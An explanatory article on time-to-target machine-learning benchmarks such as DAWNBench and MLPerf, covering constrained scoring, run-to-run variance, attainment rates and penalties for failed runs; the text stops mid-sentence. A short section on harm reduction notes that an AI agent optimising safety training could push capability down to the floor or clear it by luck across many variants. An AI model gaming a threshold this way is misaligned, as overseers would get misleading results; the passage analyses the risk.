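# Time-to-target benchmarks in machine learning and what they teach about scoring under a constraint

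## What a time-to-target benchmark measures

A time-to-target benchmark is a machine-learning competition that ranks entries by how fast they train a model to a fixed level of quality, called the target. An entry that never reaches the target records no time. The format became common with DAWNBench, which researchers at Stanford University opened in November 2017, and MLPerf, a suite of benchmarks that a consortium of companies and universities launched a year later. Later examples include AlgoPerf, which compares training algorithms on identical hardware, and several public speed records on small models.

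### Training in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training sets them. In each step, the training program feeds the network a group of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, computes a number (the loss) that grows as the outputs get worse, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The size of the group is the batch size, and a full pass through the training data is an epoch. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images, so an epoch takes 320 steps at a batch size of 4,000.

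Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the paper that introduced AlgoPerf, that most training algorithms are templates that nobody can run without filling in these values. Competitors therefore submit a complete recipe, called an entry, and one execution of it from start to finish is a run.

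Two runs of the same entry rarely give the same result. The program picks random starting weights and shuffles the data, and a number called the seed determines both. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that some pairs of seeds, used with the same training recipe, produced networks whose test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, differed by more than one percent. Fixing the seed does not remove all of this variation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports considerable variation between runs of a Go-playing program that used the same seed. One general cause is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

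A network can also fit its training examples perfectly but do badly on other data, which is known as overfitting. Benchmarks therefore check whether a network has reached the target on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. Competitors who tune their hyperparameters against the same validation set many times can still adapt to it without training on it. A stricter check needs test data that played no part in training or tuning.

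### Throughput against time to target

Many earlier benchmarks of training systems measured throughput, the number of examples a system processes per second. Throughput can be measured in a few minutes of training, but many of the changes that raise it also alter what the network learns. Storing numbers at lower precision, for instance, makes every step faster. Mattson and colleagues note that the resulting loss of accuracy may only appear after tens of epochs, too late for a short speed test to detect. They also note that with some number formats the network never reaches the accuracy it would have reached at higher precision.

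Larger batches have a similar drawback. They keep more processors busy at once, but they usually also increase the number of epochs that the network needs. If $E$ is the number of epochs to the target, $N$ the number of training examples and $R$ the throughput, then

$$T = \frac{E \cdot N}{R}.$$

Doubling $R$ halves the time only if $E$ stays the same. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) calculated both for official entries to MLPerf v0.5, the suite's first round. For each model, it compared an entry that ran on one server with eight graphics processors to an entry that ran on many machines.

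| Model and task | Machines | Batch size | Epochs to target | Gain in throughput | Gain in time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, translation | 1 → 24 | 10k → 492k | 2 → 6 | 10.9× | 3.6× |
| GNMT, translation | 1 → 32 | 1k → 8.2k | 3 → 5 | 10.9× | 6.5× |
| ResNet, image classification | 1 → 80 | 4k → 16k | 63 → 82 | 28.2× | 21.6× |
| SSD, object detection | 1 → 8 | 1.2k → 2k | 49 → 55 | 4.6× | 4.1× |
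| Mask R-CNN, object detection | 1 → 8 | 32 → 128 | 13 → 14 | 4.2× | 3.9× |

The Transformer row has the widest gap. Twenty-four machines processed data only 10.9 times as fast as one, partly because they spent about a third of each epoch exchanging updates. The larger batch also tripled the number of epochs, from two to six, and 10.9 × 2/6 gives the 3.6-fold gain in the last column. The same calculation reproduces the other four rows to within rounding. Judging the larger system by throughput would therefore overstate its gain by a factor of three. The 24-machine entry also used nearly seven times as many machine-hours, because it ran 24 machines for a little over a quarter of the time.

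A batch 49 times as large leaves one forty-ninth as many steps in each epoch, so training takes extra epochs unless the total number of steps falls by the same factor. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) describes two extremes. In one, the number of steps needed to reach a given quality falls in proportion to the batch size, so the number of epochs stays constant and bigger batches require no extra computation. In the other, the number of steps does not fall at all, and every additional example in the batch is wasted work. The Transformer entries lie somewhere between, with about one-sixteenth as many steps for a batch 49 times as large. Researchers have to find out by experiment where a given model lies.

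Even the figure of six epochs is rough. Elsewhere in their paper, Coleman and colleagues give 7.2 epochs for the 24-machine Transformer entry, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The time per epoch hardly varied, at 56.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4, so nearly all of the randomness in time to target came from the number of epochs the network needed.

### The objective

For an entry $r$ with training time $T(r)$ and quality $Q(r)$, the competition is a constrained optimisation problem:

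$$\min_{r} \; T(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(r) \ge q^{*},$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target. (If the quality measure is an error or a loss, the inequality turns round.) Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, state the current AlgoPerf version in nearly these terms: minimise the wall-clock time, meaning real elapsed time, to the validation target within a runtime budget. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the target is an error of 22.569 percent and the basic budget just under 14 hours.

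"Faster" has no definite meaning without a fixed target $q^{*}$. Dahl and colleagues plotted validation error for two runs of ResNet-50 that finished at 24.0 and 24.4 percent, and the curves crossed several times, even when each showed only the best error so far. Which run was ahead therefore depended on the target error chosen. Kasimbeg and colleagues found the same sensitivity across a whole leaderboard. When they loosened every target by 12 percent, an entry built on the optimiser Muon (an optimiser is the rule for updating the weights based on the loss) rose from sixth place to first. A ranking by time to target therefore applies only to the target used, and it gives no credit for quality beyond that target.

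A benchmark could instead combine time and accuracy into a single score, such as minutes minus $w$ times accuracy, with the lowest score winning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this when a requirement is not negotiable. The scoring weight $w$ sets the exchange rate between the two quantities without setting a level for either, so nobody can tell from $w = 1.5$ how accurate the winner will be. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, and searching for a suitable scoring weight took seven complete training runs.

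A suitable weight may also not exist. Their example minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Cosine falls as sine rises, so the best permitted point is where $\sin x$ equals $\epsilon$. The weighted version, $\cos x + c \sin x$, is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends and never at that point, whatever the value of $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at $x = 0$, which meets the limit but has the highest possible cosine.

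The same thing can happen with benchmark entries. Suppose one entry reaches 90 percent accuracy in 2 minutes, another 94 percent in 9 minutes, and another 98 percent in 10 minutes. With a target of 94 percent, the nine-minute entry wins. Under the weighted score, it loses for every $w$. The two-minute entry has the lowest score when $w$ is below 1, the ten-minute entry has the lowest when $w$ is above 1, and the two tie when $w$ is exactly 1. A buyer with no fixed requirement might well think the ten-minute entry should win, since it gains four points for one extra minute, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties can suit soft preferences. A stated target helps a competition because outsiders can check whether an entry met it, and organisers cannot relax it without visibly changing the rules.

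Another design fixes the time and ranks by quality, maximising $Q(r)$ subject to $T(r) \le t^{*}$. OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest ranks entries by the loss they reach, and its documentation page *record submissions* limits training to under ten minutes on eight H100 processors. A recipe tuned for one design can look poor under the other. Dahl and colleagues tuned ResNet-50 for the best error within 186,666 steps and again within 233,333 steps, then retrained the winner of each search with 20 seeds. The median errors were 22.7 and 22.6 percent, a smaller gap than the spread between seeds, although the first recipe took a fifth fewer steps. Both recipes lowered the learning rate on a schedule stretched to fill the budget, and training of this kind tends to give its best results near the end of such a schedule. A published result from a long run aimed at the highest accuracy is therefore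 weak evidence of how fast the method could have reached that accuracy.

### Three readings of "reached the target"

Because runs vary, $Q(r)$ is a spread of values, and the condition $Q(r) \ge q^{*}$ needs a further rule before anyone can apply it.

The simplest rule stops the clock at the first crossing, which is the first evaluation in a run where the measured score meets the target. MLPerf times each run this way. Mattson and colleagues describe a safeguard in which submitters provide five runs for vision tasks and ten for the others, and the organisers drop the fastest and slowest and average the rest. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, estimates on its *Benchmark Suite Results* page that the remaining uncertainty is very roughly 2.5 percent for imaging tasks and 5 percent for other tasks.

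Reaching the target once, on a single run, is a weak test. A competitor whose recipe succeeds one time in five, and who tries ten seeds, has an 89 percent chance of at least one success to submit. The network that succeeds is probably no better than the others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* attributes almost all of the difference between seeds to the limited size of the test set, so the network happened to suit those particular images. A score can also rise above the target and fall back within one run. This is partly why Mattson and colleagues set targets that networks reach only late in training, when the scores have settled.

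A benchmark can apply its target to the mean final score across runs, so individual runs may miss it. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the public repository for a speed record in training a small language model, requires a mean validation loss of at most 3.28, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. If an entry's true mean missed the target, results this good would occur less than one time in a hundred.

The remaining possibility is to require an attainment rate, a minimum fraction of runs that reach the target. Any ranking by time depends on some condition of this kind, because entries that never reach the target cannot be ranked. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) calls AlgoPerf's measure useful only when a large enough fraction of algorithms succeed a large enough fraction of the time.

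An invented example shows how far these rules can diverge. The target is 94 percent accuracy, and each entry gets five runs, each evaluated once, at the end.

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Final scores | 94.3, 94.2, 94.2, 94.1, 92.7 | 94.7, 94.6, 94.5, 93.8, 93.8 |
| First crossing in any one run | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Mean final score of at least 94 | fails (93.9) | passes (94.28) |
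| At least four runs in five reach 94 | passes (4 of 5) | fails (3 of 5) |

Entry A wins if the time is taken at the first crossing of the target. Entry B wins if the mean across runs must reach the target, because one bad run pulls A's mean below it. If at least 80 percent of runs must reach the target, A wins and B does not qualify. If all five runs must reach it, neither entry gets a time.

The best rule depends on what the result is for. Somebody who can train only once should care about the attainment rate. But that rate counts a run that misses by 0.2 points the same as one that collapses, and if most small differences between seeds are measurement noise, the networks from B's two failed runs may be as good as those from its successful ones. The rate is also hard to estimate from a handful of runs, because an entry that succeeds half the time will show four or more successes in five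 about 19 percent of the time. None of the three rules, as stated, counts the time an entry's failed runs used.

### The same problem with harm in place of time

An AI agent, a language model that plans and runs its own experiments, can search for training methods that make another model safer. If $H(m)$ is the rate of harmful behaviour after method $m$, and $C(m)$ is the model's score on ordinary abilities, the task is to minimise $H(m)$ subject to $C(m) \ge c^{*}$, where $c^{*}$ is a capability floor. Without the floor, a model that refuses every request would score perfectly. Ramirez and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a language model must produce no unsafe responses. If training only penalises such responses, the model may still produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. A capability floor rules out such trades below $c^{*}$, but the agent still has every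 reason to lower capability to $c^{*}$ if that reduces harm. Its scores also come from a limited set of questions and vary with the seed, so "above the floor" can be read in the same three ways as "reached the target". An agent that tries hundreds of variants also has many more chances to clear the floor by luck than a human team with ten seeds.

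## DAWNBench and the entries that did not always reach the target, 2017 to 2020

DAWNBench grew out of DAWN, a Stanford research project. The project's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017), the post that opened the competition, gave an example of a question that throughput benchmarks could not answer. Two techniques had each trained a network about three times as fast on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but nobody knew whether combining them would make training nine times as fast, or how they would affect accuracy on a harder task.

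### Tasks and rules

Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, the official results page, lists three tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 93% top-5 accuracy on the validation set |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort 32 × 32-pixel images into ten classes | 94% accuracy on the test set |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage of text | F1 score of 0.75 on the development set |

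Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no separate validation set, so a team that adjusted its recipe until it reached 94 percent was tuning on the test images.

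Each task had four leaderboards, which ranked entries by training time to the target, the dollar cost of that training on rented cloud machines, the time a trained model took to process one image or question, and the cost of processing 10,000 of them. The last two measured inference. The accuracy target was the same on every board, but teams could enter different models on different boards. Baidu, for example, entered one network for CIFAR-10 training and another for inference.

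The rules fixed the task and let entrants choose the model, software and hardware. Pricing was more restricted, as Coleman (2018) ruled out spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that providers rent at a fluctuating discount. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a small research and teaching group that won several categories, objected to this in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018). He argued that spot prices were stable in practice and about a third of the standard rate, so the official costs overstated what his team had paid.

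An entry consisted of a description and the validation accuracy after every epoch of one run. Source code was optional, although every image-classification entry linked to it. Coleman and colleagues, who included the organisers, acknowledge that this single run was "possibly cherry-picked". The organisers also disclosed in Stanford DAWN's *An End-to-End Deep Learning Benchmark and Competition* that Google and Intel, which both entered, helped fund the project.

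### From ten days to under three minutes

The organisers seeded the ImageNet leaderboard with their own results, the fastest of which took 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes on eight K80 GPUs. By the first deadline, in April 2018, Google had cut the time to 30 minutes, about 500 times faster. It used half of a TPU Pod, a cluster of Google's own AI chips that outside customers could not rent. The fastest entry on publicly available hardware, from fast.ai, took about three hours on one rented machine with eight V100 GPUs.

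The fast.ai team had decided to enter only ten days before the deadline, to try out a method called super-convergence. Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory had found that a network could train in far fewer epochs if the learning rate rose slowly to very high values. The method worked well on CIFAR-10, but Howard reports that on ImageNet the team could not reach 93 percent with such high rates. Coleman and colleagues later found the same limit in their own test runs, where aggressive learning-rate schedules reached 91 and 92 percent up to twice as fast as the official entries but never reached 93. A target of 92 percent would therefore have favoured recipes that could not produce a 93 percent network.

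For ImageNet, fast.ai switched to progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. Early epochs used images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224, and the last ones used 288 by 288. The computation in this kind of network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so an early epoch needed about a third as much as a normal one, and a late epoch about 1.65 times as much. According to Howard, small images are enough to learn what a cat looks like in general, while telling dog breeds apart takes more detail. He also credits the varied image sizes with reducing overfitting.

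The same network can handle images of every size because its filters slide across the image. Only the end of the network needs a fixed number of inputs, and a layer that averages over the whole image supplies that number at any size. Many standard implementations at the time had a fixed-size layer there instead, which Howard thinks is why many people believed a network could accept only one image size.

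The organisers reopened the leaderboard in July 2018, and the record kept falling.

| Date on the leaderboard | Team | Hardware | Time to 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Half a TPU Pod | 30 min |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIU | 128 V100s in 16 machines | 18 min 6 s |
| December 2018 | Huawei Cloud | 128 V100s | 9 min 22 s |
| May 2019 | Huawei Cloud | 128 V100s in 16 machines | 2 min 43 s |
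| March 2020 | Alibaba Cloud | 16 machines | 2 min 38 s |

DIU, fast.ai's partner on the 18-minute entry, is an innovation unit of the US Department of Defense. The May 2019 entry was 6.7 times faster than that one on the same number of V100s, so the gain must have come from something other than extra processors, such as better software, faster links between machines or a shorter training recipe. Coleman and colleagues found that upgrading TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, from version 1.7 to 1.8 was enough alone to cut the training time of an unchanged network by a factor of 1.4. The lowest training cost on the ImageNet board also fell, from \$49.30 at the end of the first round to \$7.43 in March 2020.

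### What happened when the organisers ran the entries again

Coleman and colleagues reran each entrant's published code with the same hyperparameters but different seeds, and counted how many runs reached the target.

| Entry | Dataset | Hardware | Runs | Attainment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34, fast.ai | CIFAR-10 | 8 V100s | 10 | 50% |
| Wide ResNet-34, fast.ai | CIFAR-10 | 1 V100 | 10 | 70% |
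| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 1 V100 | 10 | 90% |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai | ImageNet | 1 machine | 5 | 80% |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai | ImageNet | 4 machines | 5 | 60% |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai | ImageNet | 8 machines | 5 | 100% |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai | ImageNet | 16 machines | 5 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1 TPU | 5 | 100% |
| AmoebaNet-D | ImageNet | 1 TPU | 5 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Half a TPU Pod | 4 | 100% |

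The entry in the first row won the CIFAR-10 speed category in the first round but missed the target in half of its reruns. fast.ai's submitted run had scored 94.39 percent, well above the target. Either that run was lucky or the reruns did not fully reproduce the original conditions, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The organisers nevertheless wrote in Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) that the entries "almost always" reached the target, which is a fair description of the TPU entries but not of the CIFAR-10 winner.

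On CIFAR-10, the organisers suspected that some runs missed the target because of cyclic learning rates, the rising and falling schedules that fast.ai had taken from Smith's work. On ImageNet, Coleman and colleagues link progressive resizing to less robust convergence. The reruns are weak evidence for this link, because the 16-machine entry also used progressive resizing and all five of its runs reached the target. The link is still plausible, since a network that trains on full-sized images only in its last epochs has little time to recover if training goes badly.

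The samples are also very small. If the four-machine and sixteen-machine recipes were equally reliable and two of their ten combined runs failed by chance, both failures would be in the four-machine entry 22 percent of the time. Pooling the entries helps little. The fast.ai recipes reached the ImageNet target in 17 of 20 runs and the TPU recipes in 14 of 14. If all 34 runs had been equally likely to fail, the three failures would all have been fast.ai runs 19 percent of the time.

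Coleman and colleagues put more weight on how much the time to target varied between runs. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is normally the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was at most 5.3 percent for the single-machine entries and below 14 percent for everything they analysed, including entries to MLPerf, and they concluded that time to target is a stable measure. One version of the paper loosely describes the coefficient as the ratio of the variance to the mean. That ratio would be in units of time, so the published percentages presumably follow the normal definition.

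The larger problem is that a run that never reaches the target has no time to target. Coleman and colleagues do not state how they treated such runs, and the natural reading is that they left them out. If so, the 3.8 percent coefficient of variation they give for the winning CIFAR-10 entry describes only the five runs that succeeded. One would expect a low figure from those runs, because the learning rate follows a schedule of fixed length and the accuracy settles only near the end of it, so every successful run reaches the target at about the same time. Chance mostly affects whether a run reaches the target at all, which the coefficient does not measure. Somebody who repeated the winning recipe until it worked would need two runs on average, but the leaderboard counted the time for only one.

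### Were the fast networks worse on new images?

Coleman and colleagues collected new test images from the photo site Flickr to check whether the fast recipes had merely adapted to the validation set. They searched for the keywords attached to each ImageNet class and kept only pictures posted after 1 January 2014, to avoid overlap with ImageNet. A person then judged whether each of the top five results showed the class. This gave 2,864 images in 886 of the 1,000 classes. For comparison, they used stock networks whose trained weights come with PyTorch, another machine-learning library.

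| Network | Top-5 accuracy on the Flickr images |
|---|---|
| Stock ResNet-18 | 89.5% |
| Stock ResNet-50 | 92.2% |
| Stock ResNet-152 | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, 1 TPU entry | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai entry on 8 V100s | 91.9% |
| AmoebaNet-D, 1 TPU entry | 91.3% |

The fast entries fall on both sides of the stock ResNet-50, and Coleman and colleagues concluded that optimising for speed had not cost accuracy on new data. How much this supports depends on the precision of the test. For a network with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is

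$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.922 \times 0.078}{2864}} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5 percentage points. If the errors of two networks were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.7 points. A gap would then have to reach about 1.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a real loss of two points would still escape notice about one time in five.

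The test can therefore detect a large loss. It clearly separates the stock ResNet-18 from the stock ResNet-50, which are 2.7 points apart. It cannot rule out a loss of half a point or a point, and one would expect small losses from recipes with so little margin above the target. The widest gap between a fast entry and the stock ResNet-50 is 0.9 points, or 26 images.

That gap may be more informative than it looks, because all the networks were tested on the same images and networks tend to misclassify the same hard ones. If only one of the two was right on just 5 percent of the images, and they were both right or both wrong on the rest, the standard error of the gap would drop to about 0.4 points, and 0.9 points would be just over two standard errors. The totals do not show how often this happened. AmoebaNet-D also has a different design from ResNet-50, found by computer search, so the gap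 combines the effects of the design and of training for speed. The two ResNet-50 entries are easier to compare with the stock version because they share its design. One differs from it by 0.4 points and the other by 0.3 in the opposite direction.

This test would miss one kind of overfitting at any sample size. Researchers developed the stock networks on the same ImageNet validation set. If years of work on that set had inflated everybody's scores, the fast and stock networks would lose about the same amount of accuracy on new pictures.

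Coleman and colleagues also tested how well the features of fast.ai's ImageNet network carried over to other tasks. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer ten times on each of three new datasets. On cats against dogs and on butterflies, the fast.ai network did about as well as the stock ResNet-50. On Birds-200, the hardest of the three, it scored 35.7 percent, 1.87 points below the ResNet-50. The spread across repeats was only about half a point, so the difference between those two networks is real. It is weaker evidence about the training recipe, because retraining only the last layer doesn't show how much the features would vary from one full training run to another.

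DAWNBench had no translation task, so the researchers took translation entries from MLPerf's first round and scored them on newstest2017, a set of news sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation. They concluded from the image and translation results that models trained for speed generalise nearly as well as others. The translation check makes it less likely that the Flickr result was peculiar to photographs, though it too compares scores on a limited sample.

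### David Page's CIFAR-10 entries

The biggest advance on CIFAR-10 after the first round came from one person, David Page of the company myrtle.ai, using a single V100 processor. He published his code along with a series of posts, *How to Train Your ResNet*. Ecosyste.ms' *cifar10-fast*, an index page for that code, gives 79 seconds for an early version. His official entry of November 2018 took 75 seconds. The fast.ai winner had needed 174 seconds on eight V100s, so Page used about one-nineteenth of the processor time.

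Page kept working on his recipe after that entry. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reports that Page's final version, from 2019, took 26 seconds on one V100. The last official record, set in December 2019, was 10 seconds. The four people who set it ran a modified version of Page's recipe on eight V100s, so they finished in less than half the time but used about three times as much processor time.

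Jordan (2023) rewrote Page's final script in a more readable form as *dawnbench_dpage.py*. The script trains for only ten epochs. Before training, it calculates the first layer's weights from the statistics of small patches of the training images, then freezes them. It sets the learning rate for the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs, 64 times higher than for the other weights. It also keeps a running average of the weights and tests the network with that average, which smooths out fluctuations from the last few steps.

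Page's official entry scored 94.08 percent, eight images above the target out of 10,000. In Stanford DAWN's full list of CIFAR-10 results, all nine entries from November 2018 onwards scored between 94.02 and 94.23 percent, while the organisers' 15 results from October 2017 had a median of 94.46. Later entrants evidently cut their training until they barely passed, as expected when accuracy above the target does not count. The average scores of their training recipes may be even closer to the target than the listed scores, because nobody could submit a run that fell short.

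Jordan ran Page's original code for the final recipe 400 times and got a mean accuracy of 94.10 percent, just above the target. If individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.14 points, which Jordan gives as typical for CIFAR-10, about 76 percent of them would have reached the target. Page's recipe therefore passes a rule based on the mean, which Jordan adopted for his own later records, but would fail a rule that required 80 percent of runs to succeed.

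### Did better predictions hide a cost?

Page's final recipe and the 10-second winner both used a form of test-time augmentation. They ran the trained network on each test image and on its mirror image, then averaged the two answers. Averaging usually cancels some errors, so a network that would otherwise fall just short of the target can reach it, and training can stop earlier. But each prediction takes two passes through the network instead of one. In Jordan's rewrite of Page's script, the timer stops before this evaluation begins.

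The trick moved a very small amount of computation out of the timed part. Training on one image takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction for it. Ten epochs of 50,000 images therefore take about as much as 1.5 million predictions, and the extra pass over 10,000 mirrored test images adds less than one percent. Including it would have lengthened Page's 26 seconds by about 0.2 seconds. Jordan's timing includes the test predictions, and he still found it worthwhile to average six views of each image instead of two.

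The extra computation matters more to somebody who goes on to use the network. Jordan's change from two views to six saved 1.2 epochs of training, or about 180,000 passes through the network, but it added four passes to every later prediction. After about 45,000 predictions, the user has used more computation than the shorter training saved. DAWNBench did measure inference, but on separate leaderboards open to other networks, so a team that relied on averaging to win on training time did not have to show how much computation its predictions took.

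Jordan's own recipes show most clearly how much of the accuracy came from averaging. Without it, his 94 percent recipe had a mean accuracy of only 93.2 percent. A user who wanted 94 percent from one-pass predictions would have to train for longer, and could not tell from the leaderboard how much longer.

The 18-minute ImageNet entry gained from a similar change. The usual practice was to crop each photograph to a central square at test time, which discards the edges. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, reports that using the whole rectangular picture instead cut the time needed to reach 93 percent accuracy by 23 percent. The network passed the test earlier because it was given more of each picture, not because it learned faster. This improvement is useful to anyone who can also use whole pictures, and it takes less computation than averaging several crops. However,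 it means that a difference between two entries' times could come from how they made predictions as well as from how they trained.

### Why DAWNBench closed

The organisers knew about the unreliable entries by June 2018, when they published their first reruns. A month later, they reopened the competition with the same tasks, targets and instructions (Stanford DAWN, *Announcing Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench*, 2018). The main change was that they would review only results in the top five of any leaderboard. Coleman and colleagues recommended that future benchmarks collect trained weights, predictions and machine configurations as well as code, because code alone was often not enough to reproduce a result.

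The targets were also falling behind the best models. Coleman and colleagues had argued that a target must be close to the best accuracy available, or teams will find shortcuts that work only at lower accuracy. They noted that the best SQuAD models had improved greatly since the launch, but the SQuAD target stayed at 0.75 until the end. That task attracted few entries, some without code, and the rerun study left it out.

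DAWNBench stopped accepting entries on 27 March 2020. In Stanford DAWN's *Ending Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench*, the organisers said they wanted to consolidate the work around MLPerf, which they had helped to found. By then MLPerf had held two training rounds and one inference round, and more than 60 organisations supported it. MLPerf also required several runs for each training result, while DAWNBench had required only one.

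## What a run that misses the target should cost

DAWNBench's leaderboards listed the time of one successful run and did not penalise failures. To penalise them, a benchmark's designers must decide whether a run that crossed the target really reached it, and how much time to add for a run that did not. People who compare logic solvers, black-box optimisers and quantum annealers have also had to penalise failed runs, and each group chose a different penalty.

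### Passing the target by chance

Suppose the noise in an evaluation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an entry's true quality lies one $\sigma$ below the target. One check then passes with a probability of about 0.16, the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation above its mean. Over $k$ independent checks, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^k,$$

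which is 82 percent for ten checks. A rule that stops the clock at the first crossing would therefore let this entry through about four times in five. Even an entry two standard deviations below the target would pass 21 percent of the time. To hold that risk to 5 percent over ten checks, the organisers would have to set the target about 2.6 standard deviations above the quality they want to keep out.

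Checks on ten networks trained from different seeds are nearly independent, but ten checks within one run are correlated, because the weights change little between neighbouring checks and the validation examples stay the same. A lucky score therefore tends to be followed by another. If every pair of checks has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass in ten falls from 82 to 54 percent. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 30 percent, and if the noise is identical every time it is 16 percent, the same as for a single check. Extra checks never lower the chance, however, so a competitor who may choose how often to evaluate has a reason to do it often. One more check on fresh test data would remove most of the advantage, because the entry would pass it only 16 percent of the time, however many checks came before.

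Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that a lucky score on CIFAR-10 barely carries over to other test images. He trained a network 60,000 times with a 64-epoch recipe and got a mean accuracy of 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. A few runs passed 95 percent. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

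Shorter training gave a different result. With a four-epoch recipe, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, but random errors on individual images would account for only 0.22. Those figures imply that about 85 percent of the variance came from real differences between the networks. Networks that did well on one half of the images also tended to do well on the other. People competing on speed cut training as short as they can, so some of their lucky runs may have produced networks that really are better, and how many depends on the recipe.

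### The expected time with restarts

Let $p$ be the attainment rate, $T_s$ the length of a successful run and $T_f$ the length of a failed one. A user trains, checks the result, and starts again with a new seed after each failure. The expected total time $E$ satisfies

$$E = p\,T_s + (1-p)(T_f + E),$$

because a failure costs $T_f$ and leaves the user back at the beginning. Solving for $E$ gives

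$$E = T_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,T_f.$$

If each run reaches the target with probability $p$, an average of $(1-p)/p$ runs fail before the first success. If every run lasts $T$ and $p = 0.6$, the rate that Coleman and colleagues measured for one of fast.ai's ImageNet entries, the expected time to reach the target is $T/0.6$, or about $1.67T$.

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses this formula to compare black-box optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a function only by trying inputs. It counts function evaluations instead of seconds, so the score does not depend on the computer. The estimate is the total number of evaluations in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. The paper traces this estimate to a 1997 paper by K. Price, and the formula for the expected value to a 2005 analysis by Auger and Hansen. For three successes in five runs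 of length $T$, the estimate is $5T/3$, which is again $1.67T$.

An entrant cannot lower this score by building a retry into the entry. Suppose the recipe trains a second time whenever the first attempt misses the target. The attainment rate rises from 60 to 84 percent, but the average run lasts $1.4T$, so the score is still $1.4T/0.84 = 1.67T$. A companion paper on the software platform, also titled *COCO* (2016), notes more generally that restarts raise the success rate but usually leave the assessment unchanged, because the extra successes take longer to reach.

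Stopping bad runs early lowers the score. Detecting failures after a fifth of the usual time would cut the expected total from $1.67T$ to $1.13T$. Hansen and colleagues note that this dependence on stopping rules is a disadvantage if one regards the rules as a trivial detail, and an advantage if one regards them as part of the method. In training, a collapsed run is easy to spot early, but a run that will end 0.1 points short of the target usually is not.

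The formula also breaks down when no run succeeds, because it divides by zero. More fundamentally, restarting is useful only if a successful run is better than a failed one. *Speeding up Quantum Annealing with Engineered Dephasing* (2024) justifies repeated attempts on the grounds that solutions to its problems are hard to find but easy to verify. A noisy accuracy score is a less reliable check. If an entry's failed networks are as good as its successful ones, as in Jordan's 64-epoch runs, a user who retrains until one passes uses extra time without getting a better network. A restart penalty is therefore appropriate only when the failed runs are really worse.

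### Penalties in solver competitions

Competitions between solvers usually charge a fixed penalty. A SAT solver, for example, decides whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, and the organisers stop it at a time limit. *ParamILS* (2014), a paper on tuning solvers automatically that first appeared in 2009, defines the penalised average runtime as a mean over all runs that counts each failure as a multiple $c$ of the limit $\kappa$. For an entry whose successful runs last $T$, this is

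$$\mathrm{PAR}_c = p\,T + (1-p)\,c\,\kappa.$$

*ParamILS* uses $c = 10$. If the limit equals $T$, the example entry scores $0.6T + 0.4 \times 10T = 4.6T$. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) calls the tenfold version one of the most common measures for programs that choose between solvers.

Current competitions use milder penalties. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets a limit of 5,000 seconds in the main track and counts an unsolved problem as taking twice that long. PB26, a 2026 contest for a related kind of solver, also adopted the double penalty for its main rankings. Earlier editions ranked solvers by the number of problems solved and used time only to break ties.

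The double penalty gives the example entry $1.4T$, which is less than the $1.67T$ that restarts would cost. The two scores agree when

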